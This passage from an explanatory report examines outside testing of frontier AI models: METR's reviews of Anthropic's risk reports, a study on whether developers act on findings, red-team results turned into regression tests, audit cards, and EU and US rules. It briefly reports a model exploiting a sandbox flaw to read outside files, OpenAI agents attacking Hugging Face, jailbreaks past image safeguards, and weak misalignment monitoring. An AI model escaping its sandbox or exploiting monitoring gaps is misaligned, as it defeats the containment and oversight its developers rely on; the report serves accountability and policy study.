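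The critics are right that this is not employee-level access. How much that matters depends on the claim being checked. METR probably needs a training run's records more than office messages to find out what happened in that run. But an assessor would learn a lot from Slack and unplanned conversations about whether staff follow up a monitoring system's warnings. Von Arx's point was that employees tell outsiders what they have missed, and an assessor can hardly ask for a document it doesn't know exists.

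The pilots are also short. Transluce's is six weeks long, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such work might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings when making decisions.

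A dispute over unofficial contact with METR had already shown why the rules on conversations matter. OpenAI dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, instead treated the dismissals as evidence that it is dangerous to let AI companies police themselves.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company can have a legitimate rule against leaks and still use it in a way that keeps bad news from its assessors. Judging the dismissals would require knowing what the researchers shared, whether it concerned a serious danger and whether they had tried internal channels first. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees now have a reason to be careful around METR. The approved list gives some of them a safe way to talk, but an employee with something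 awkward to report may not be on it, and may not want OpenAI to know that they asked to be.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR check a written argument in addition to testing models. Anthropic writes a long report on why it considers the risk from its models low, publishes a redacted version and shows METR the full text. METR saw both versions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, also includes a synopsis of the redactions, so the public can learn what kind of evidence is missing even though it can't read the evidence.

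Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a model called Mythos 5 and another identified only as "Model 2". In the section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it did exist.

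METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

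The full report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would probably have come away with too favourable a view. Readers can learn the direction of that error from the review, but they can't judge its size without the examples.

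Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to feedback while Anthropic was checking the draft but changed none of its conclusions. Allowing a fairly critical review to be published is evidence of Anthropic's good faith in this case, but it doesn't make the veto a good rule for future reviews.

METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced its plan for deeper access. It then carried out what it calls a "high-access" assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had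 already crossed an early warning threshold.

The public saw less of the evidence this time, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because competitors would want a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

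The two reviews suggest that deeper access may reduce the share of the evidence that a reviewer can publish. METR needed no redactions when it had read only one document, but it had more information to keep confidential once it had seen much more.

METR also used a similar arrangement with several developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could publish. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of product releases, so it can cover models that are never released to the public.

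### What readers gain from a reviewer they have to trust

A trusted reviewer can change a reader's mind without showing the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer's monitoring is adequate. A reviewer with full access approves adequate monitoring 90% of the time and mistakenly approves inadequate monitoring 20% of the time. If the reviewer approves, the reader's estimate should rise to

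(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69,

or about 91%. If the reviewer disapproves, it should fall to 0.07 / 0.31, or about 23%. Either verdict is informative, even if the public never sees a page of the evidence.

A veto does little harm to this calculation if readers know that the review took place, because they can interpret silence as disapproval. But if the developer secretly hires five such reviewers and their mistakes are independent, inadequate monitoring has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of getting at least one approval. If the developer then publishes one approval, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 78%. A tester that announces its engagement at the start, as Apollo and Transluce did, makes it much harder for the developer to hide unfavorable reviews. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who knows about the veto doesn't soften its verdict to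 avoid it.

Readers have to guess the 90% and 20% figures, which depend on the reviewer's skill and independence, and secret evidence makes both hard to check. Even an expert reviewer may not be able to settle what the evidence shows. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence on Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so another qualified group might have interpreted it differently. Giving a second reviewer the same access would therefore help readers more than a longer public summary, but METR is already involved at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and few other groups have been inside either company.

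## Whether developers report and act on outside findings

A tester can publish a serious weakness without affecting the model. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that such findings had an effect. They found no adequate public response from the company concerned for 86% of the serious findings they examined.

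The team started with 449 reports on frontier models, the most advanced models of their time, published between March 2023 and August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were evidence-based adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer. Each of the 211 also described a possible hazard by the standards of AI developers' own published safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the finding as an outsider's personal concern. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.

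Casper and colleagues checked whether companies had responded to each of the 179 findings with a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. To count, the mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to have described it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. Companies met this standard for 25 findings. Another team might judge proportionality differently in some cases, but it would have to reclassify many findings to change the overall result.

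The reports came from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. A firm that publishes its results, as Irregular does, could count as an evaluation organisation. A vendor's confidential report to a client could not be in the sample, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often clients ignore the vendors they hire. That rate may well be lower. The bank in the earlier example asked and paid for its list of leaks, so it has more reason to act than a developer that receives an uninvited paper.

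### Why silence is weak evidence of inaction

A company can fix a problem without announcing it, and sometimes it has good reason to say little. In March 2026 METR examined how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to GovAI. A detailed public account of the repairs could show an attacker, or a later model trained on that account, how the monitoring works.

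A company may also announce a fix without crediting anyone. The companies whose chatbots GAO tested, for example, said they had improved their models and safeguards. GAO's tests came too late for the Belfer Center's sample, but such an assurance would not have counted because it named no specific mitigation. Companies also had less than three months to respond to a report from late August before the Belfer Center's study came out.

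The 25 documented responses are therefore a minimum, if the companies described them truthfully. If developers had also fixed half of the other 154 problems without saying so, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, but the published record would look the same as if they had fixed none of the 154.

Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is little public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. A silent fix protects users as well as an announced one, but it is much less useful to a company deciding whether to build on the model. That company has to repeat the attack to learn whether it still works, and it may not have the prompts.

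The study found documented uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It also compared AI testers with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to a finding, repairing the fault and verifying the repair. Security firms already verify repairs when they retest a client's system after a penetration test.

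### A finding that changed a safeguard

At least one case from OpenAI's early red teaming meets most of the study's standard. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside testers of the image generator DALL·E found "visual synonyms", descriptions of one thing that produce a picture resembling another, which got past the defences against sexual images. According to the paper, OpenAI strengthened those defences before it released the system. The paper documents the finding, the safeguard and the order of events, but it is OpenAI's own account.

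The outside recommendations that OpenAI adopted for gpt-oss are a weaker example, because they concerned the method of a test, not the model's behaviour.

Outside results that stopped a release are harder to find. None of the six public cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 led a developer to withhold a model. Developers may ignore bad results, or they may usually be able to fix what testers find before release. The DALL·E case fits the second explanation, but a single case that the developer chose can't show which is more common.

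### From a tester's notes to an automated test

Much of what developers do with red teamers' work never appears as a separate fix. For example, developers use successful attacks to build automated tests, which they can run on every later model.

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran outside testing in 2024. The company chose testers with relevant expertise, decided which version of the model they would use, and gave them instructions and an interface. Testers recorded each finding in a set format, usually with the prompt, the output, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then combined the records and built evaluations from them. People could write a first set of attacks by hand, and a model could generate many more in the same style.

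The bank could do the same with its 30 successful prompts. It might have a model write 20 variants of each, for a total of 600 tests, and state what the chatbot should do in each. Software could then run all 600 whenever the bank changed the chatbot. Programmers call this regression testing, because it checks whether an old fault has come back.

Human testers remain useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for. Red teamers working on GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Probably no existing benchmark tested for this, but once someone has reported the fault, a developer can write an automated test for it.

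OpenAI still works this way. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and new attacks from its latest automated red teamers. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI compared Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests drawn from both human red teaming and real use. Astra responded more safely and refused fewer harmless requests, so the gain did not come simply from refusing requests indiscriminately.

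Developers can also train on the attacks. They pair each one with the response they want, or reward the model when it resists, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. This risks putting the same attacks in both the training data and the test. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share Astra did not refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. If Astra had trained on those same jailbreaks, or on close variants of them, the improvement would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

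All 600 tests are variants of 30 prompts, so holding back half at random would leave variants of nearly every prompt in both halves and would not solve the bank's problem. The bank would do better to train on every variant of 20 prompts and test on every variant of the other 10. Even then, the held-back prompts come from the same vendor as the training prompts and may reflect the vendor's habits.

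A developer that trains on findings may also not know whether one tester's jailbreak, among thousands of training examples, made any difference. It could use every finding it received and still score zero on the Belfer Center's measure. Regression tests can avoid this problem because each finding can have its own entry. The developer could publish a list of reference numbers showing which attacks worked on the old model and which still work on the new one, without revealing the attacks themselves.

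However, developers would be checking their own fixes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside assessment of AI companies, notes that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. A tester who found a fault in one version may never get to check whether the next version has it too.

Developers may also have a legitimate reason not to act on a finding. Testers may see an early version of a model with no safeguards, a later one with some or all of them, or the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues note that results from an early version can be obsolete by the time the system is ready. If a tester reports that a model without safeguards answers dangerous questions, that is useful information about its capability, but the planned safeguards may already deal with the problem.

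### Who carries out the tests in system cards

The public would usually learn about a model developer's own testing from the system card. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 166 from outside, or a little over two per card.

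The same few outside groups appeared in several developers' cards, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. The mapping counts all these groups as third parties, including any that developers hired. The groups' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance. A tester with few possible funders has more to lose by annoying one of them, though concentration alone doesn't prove bias.

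The 68% is a share of evaluations, and a months-long red-teaming exercise counts the same as a quick benchmark. The mapping also depends on what developers cite and what testers and funders disclose. If a developer pays a vendor for a test and leaves it out of the card, the test doesn't appear, so the mapping can't show how much commercial red teaming takes place. Undisclosed payments would also make its count of developer-funded testers too low.

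Another, less obvious problem with internal testing is that the developer chooses the subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on matters such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs. It found that developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on environmental impact was declining. Longpre and colleagues argue that independent testers can examine a wider range of subjects, because there are far more potential testers outside a company than inside it.

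Many models come with no published safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. The companies may have tested many of the others privately, and counting releases may exaggerate the gap if a large share were minor variants of one model. Even so, a buyer choosing among those models would usually have had no published safety results to consult.

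### Audit Cards as a checklist

Naming the tester explains only a small part of a test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose a standard list of the context that should accompany any evaluation. They drew the list from 25 earlier works and refined it through interviews with people who design, write or use evaluations.

An audit card has six parts:

- **Who** tested the system, including their expertise and background.
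- **What** they tested, including the exact version, the threat model and the changes that would make the result out of date.
- **How** they tested it, and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources**, such as whether safeguards were on and how much time and computing power the testers had.
- **Integrity**, which covers how the developer chose the testers, what it paid them and what the contract forbade.
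- **Review**, meaning who checked the work and how readers can report mistakes.

Testers should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout the card, though they can redact confidential details. The card need not be a separate document, since a developer could add the same information to a system card.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports that developers and outside testers published from 2023 to 2025. They gave each part 0 if the report had no information on it, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. They scored how fully each report described the test, not how good the test was.

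| Part of the card | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What | 1.25 |
| How | 1.15 |
| Review | 1.10 |
| Who | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave information on integrity, and those mostly described the contracts of people hired to provide a human comparison rather than the testers' contracts. Seven described the testers' access or resources. None stated what would make its results obsolete. Cisco broke R1's safeguards with every request it tried, and DeepSeek's report on that model averaged 0.22 across all categories, tied for the lowest score.

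The sample is small and old by the standards of the field, and a three-point scale loses a lot of detail. But the weakest areas are those where a commercial relationship matters most. Readers who know the benchmark and the score but not the terms of the contract can't judge whether the tester was free to report a worse score.

Fuller reports also take time, as the proposal acknowledges, and small testers may have little to spare. The extra work should shrink, since a vendor could reuse much of the section on its staff and methods from one job to the next. Verification is a harder problem, because a tester can enter false information on every line of an audit card.

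The checklist covers what changed after reviewers commented on the report, but not what the developer changed after reading it. An audit card could therefore be complete even if the test it describes had no effect.

### Three recent system cards

The opening summary is the part of a system card that most people are likely to read, but three summaries from 2026 leave a lot to later pages. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic cites a benchmark from Gray Swan. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it describes an incident during external testing in which the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside. The GPT-6 Astra card credits a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing.

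The table applies the relevant parts of the audit card to those passages and adds a row for the resulting change. A dash means the passage doesn't cover the point, though the body of the card may.

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Gray Swan, as source of the benchmark | "A partner" | Internal and external testers |
| Access | — | — | — |
| Attempts | — | — | — |
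| Scoring | Best result so far on prompt injection, without the figure | Low severity, in Anthropic's judgement | More robust than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Resulting change | — | — | Repairs, new training and regression tests |

The summary for Mythos 5 is the easiest to follow up because it names the vendor, Gray Swan. Gray Swan publishes its scores and describes its method, so a reader can look for the missing figure and its unit. The summary leaves out Gray Swan's commercial ties to Anthropic, which would appear next to the score on an audit card.

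Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the sandbox incident, since it was unflattering and Anthropic thought it minor. But the partner is unnamed, so readers can't ask whether it agrees with the severity rating or tell whether it was a vendor, a nonprofit or a government body.

OpenAI's summary describes a response in the most detail, but it reports only the programme's overall effect, so readers can't match an individual outside finding to a specific fix.

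The body of a card can be much more informative. One earlier Anthropic card has separate sections on external red teaming and on a live bug bounty, in which a company pays people who report faults. But *Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards vary substantially in how they describe outside testers and often leave out details of the method.

Sometimes a vendor's own report supplies some of the missing information. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's hacking ability with GPT-5.6 Sol's. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated attacks on networks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It rose only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

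Developers tend to choose less plain words than that for themselves, which is a reason to let vendors publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the company also writes its own summary of a tester's key findings. Readers can compare the two versions when both exist, but the developer's version may be the only one if the contract requires the developer's approval.

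Irregular's two scores of 100% also leave no room to measure further improvement, so Irregular will need harder tasks for Astra's successors. Scores on those tasks won't be directly comparable with these.

OpenAI strengthened Astra's defences against hackers by training it to refuse more cyber requests, applying a stricter boundary to accounts it considers risky, and monitoring high-risk users across a wider context. These measures address the kind of danger that Irregular described. But OpenAI attributes the higher refusal rate to new training techniques, and unless it credits Irregular elsewhere, the measures would not count as a response to Irregular under the Belfer Center's definition. Irregular's results may have prompted some of the measures, or OpenAI may have planned them all beforehand.

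### What developers have promised to do

Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage the most serious risks, could settle in advance which findings require action. Casper and colleagues took their standard for a hazard from these frameworks. In July the Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

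The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that includes commitments to third-party audits. An audit can establish whether a finding is sound, but the developer can't determine from the framework how to respond unless it sets a threshold to compare the finding with. Irregular's 100% is a clear enough measurement, but a company is obliged to act on such a result only if it has said beforehand what score is too high and has named someone with the authority to delay the release.

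## What regulators ask of outside testers

A legislature could set that score and give a regulator the power to delay a release. The European and American rules in force in late 2026 don't go that far. They let developers choose their own thresholds, and on outside testing they mostly call for developers to look for a tester or disclose whether they used one.

News coverage can blur the difference between a law, a promise that a company can break without penalty, and a bill that may never pass. All three concern the developers of the most powerful models, so none would require the bank in the earlier example to hire a tester, because it only rents its model.

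### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by running and documenting adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

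The requirement to use an outside tester comes from a voluntary code of practice. Signing the code gives developers a recognised way to comply with the EU AI Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way. The testing rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its drafters expected to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model before release. They can skip the external testing if the model is about as safe as an older model that counts as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher than the older one on benchmarks of both general and dangerous capabilities, so a developer's strongest new model would rarely qualify.

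A developer can also skip the outside test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable while qualified testers are scarce, but the developer also sets the contract terms. If every good tester refuses the contract because it lets the developer veto publication, the developer may still be exempt.

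To qualify, an evaluator must know the particular risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and be willing to protect commercial secrets. Evaluators can show their expertise with a PhD, a widely used test they developed or three years of relevant work. A think tank called interface had recommended that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also accredit evaluators, but the code lets the developer choose the evaluator and requires it to explain that choice to the AI Office.

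The evaluator must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Accepting a fee doesn't necessarily make an evaluator dependent, so a vendor that earns 2% of its revenue from one developer would probably pass, and one that earns 60% probably would not. The code sets no percentage limit. It also doesn't specify how to treat a case like Transluce's, where much of the money came from a developer's employees rather than the developer itself.

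The access rules are more generous than common practice. Evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough computing power. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers had only days before a release, and that researchers often shared a single connection to the model with a cap on its use.

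The code of practice requires tests to be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A developer can show this with a successful rerun by an independent team, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. A test can therefore meet the standard even if no second team has run it and the public has seen none of the prompts.

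The AI Office gets far more information than the public does. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must normally give the office an unredacted report with all the relevant results, the tasks, the scoring method and the access that outside evaluators had. The developer must also include any available reports from those evaluators, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If 6% of a test's questions were faulty, five random samples would include none of the faulty ones about 73% of the time (0.94⁵). The office can ask for more samples, and would need to if it wanted to check a test's quality.

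The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Developers can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary needs to give only high-level results, so it could omit the number of attempts and the tester's name.

Researchers who study a model after its release have stronger rights to publish. Under the code, developers must give a suitable number of them free access, including to a version with few safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who follow the code's rules on responsible testing. A developer can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The code has no such limit for evaluators who test before release, so a vendor could still sign a contract like OpenAI's from 2025,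 which set no deadline for approval.

After a bad result from an outside evaluator, the developer may still release the model, but only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. It must also tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision, which the Belfer Center's researchers could seldom find out from public sources.

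### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires disclosure of outside testing but not the testing itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

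The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though it could comply by reporting that none were. The law doesn't define a third-party evaluator, so a hired vendor presumably counts.

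The law is stricter about outside tests that a developer has already promised. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so one that commits to outside tests before every release can face a civil penalty for skipping them. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules might lead cautious developers to make fewer commitments.

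Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and they must keep the full version for five years. The description resembles METR's synopsis of Anthropic's redactions, except that the developer writes it and no outside reviewer has to check it.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance and relying on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill might have helped. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started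 only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure and doesn't require developers to hire an outside tester. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's legislature has since revisited who should count as a tester. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI endorsed two bills that had passed the legislature by September and were on their way to Governor Newsom. SB 813 would set up a process to designate qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. These bills could help buyers tell careful vendors from careless ones, if registration requires more than filling in a form.

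### The federal position in late 2026

Congress has not required outside testing. The federal government relies instead on an accord that President Trump and six companies announced on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also suggests that the accord has little legal force.

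Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and it is unclear whether they will attack any models, since an auditor could check that a company followed its own controls without sending any prompts.

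In August, the government also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released it. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what the government asks testers to look for, even if a company announces that it has followed the framework.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, would legally require independent audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed it on 23 July with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's requirements, which also include model cards and incident reports, would vary with the size of the developer. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a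 top OpenAI executive endorsed the bill.

The sponsors also want uniform national standards instead of differing state laws. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, including the nonprofit tester FAR.AI, argue that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, and that audits must be both mandatory and independent. Mandatory audits could bring testers more work, but FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek also give it some first-hand knowledge of why they might be needed. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

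In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic can afford testing that would burden a smaller rival. It is weaker if the rules apply only to the few largest developers, as Amodei's plan for frontier labs suggests.

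Existing federal law may already cover claims about outside tests. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and its long-standing policy requires an advertiser that cites tests to have the kind of evidence it describes. A company could break that rule by advertising a safety test as "independent" if a contractor ran the test but the company controlled the findings.

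In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Outside testers examine some of the same subjects, but the reported requests don't show that the FTC is investigating claims that cite their tests. The investigation gives companies a reason to word such claims carefully, but it hasn't yet set a standard for how to word them.

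### Five questions for each regime

The table compares the European code, the Californian law and the White House accord. A dash means that published accounts leave the point open.

| | EU code (voluntary route to compliance with a law) | SB 53 (law) | White House accord (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester? | The developer, using the code's criteria | The developer, if it wants one | The company |
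| Who pays? | No rule, but the tester must not depend on the developer | No rule | Presumably the company, which hires the auditor |
| What method must developers document? | Tasks, scoring, access and sample outputs | A summary of risk assessments and outsiders' involvement | — |
| Who may see it? | The AI Office in full, the public in summary | The public, apart from redactions | A board committee reviews compliance |
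| What follows an adverse finding? | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | Whatever the developer's framework promises | — |

The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan are too unsettled for most of these questions to have answers yet. The last question does have a clear answer under Amodei's plan, which is that the government could stop the training.

In all three columns the developer picks the tester, whereas in an experiment in Gujarat the regulator's side assigned the auditors. The European code has by far the strongest documentation requirements. A well-staffed AI Office could use that documentation to reproduce some tests, or at least find their faults, but the public would still depend on trust about as much as before. When a test finds a problem, none of the three requires the original tester to come back and check the repair. Payment-card rules call for such a check after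 a penetration test.

### Government institutes and vendors

A government can also do the testing itself. The UK AI Security Institute employs researchers, writes its own tests and examines some models before release, so it can replace some of the testing a developer might otherwise buy from a vendor. It also works with vendors, as in its contest with Gray Swan, and gives away Inspect, software that other testers use. Governments can also be vendors' clients, and Harmony Intelligence had worked with a government by the end of its first year.

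State testers have access to secret knowledge about threats, an advantage vendors can't easily match. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking test would require information about unpublished software flaws, which costs $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. He would have to bid for it against the Russian and North Korean governments.

The British institute has nonetheless declined to certify models as safe. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, calls the science "too nascent" for that. One reason, according to the institute's explanation of its methods, is that it did not know how close its tests came to a model's full abilities, and users might later find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. Automated tests also did not mirror real use.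 Expert red teaming came closer but covered fewer subjects, and testers usually tried each scenario only once.

Time also limited the testing. The institute planned to start with automated tests, which took one to two weeks including checks and reporting, and to add several weeks of expert work only if the early results looked worrying. A false negative in the automated tests could therefore prevent the expert work. Models and methods have changed greatly since then, but a certificate would still have to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

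The institute described itself as both a "constructive partner" to developers and an independent check on them. Partnership gets it early access, but could also make it reluctant to embarrass a company whose next model it hopes to see. A vendor that hopes to be hired again has a similar incentive, though a government institute doesn't need the company's money.

The American equivalent is in a weaker position. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency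 officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there.

CAISSI may still be useful to the government, which can read its findings, but a state tester that publishes nothing is not much better for the public than a vendor bound by a nondisclosure agreement. Closer ties to the White House also create a new conflict of interest, because the White House has promoted an accord under which companies largely police themselves, and bad test results could embarrass it too.

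### Who can be trusted to test

The White House's preference for self-policing set off a contest over which outsiders should do the checking. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers.

Critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for their ties to effective altruism and their personal ties to the AI companies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it regard advanced AI as a grave danger. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

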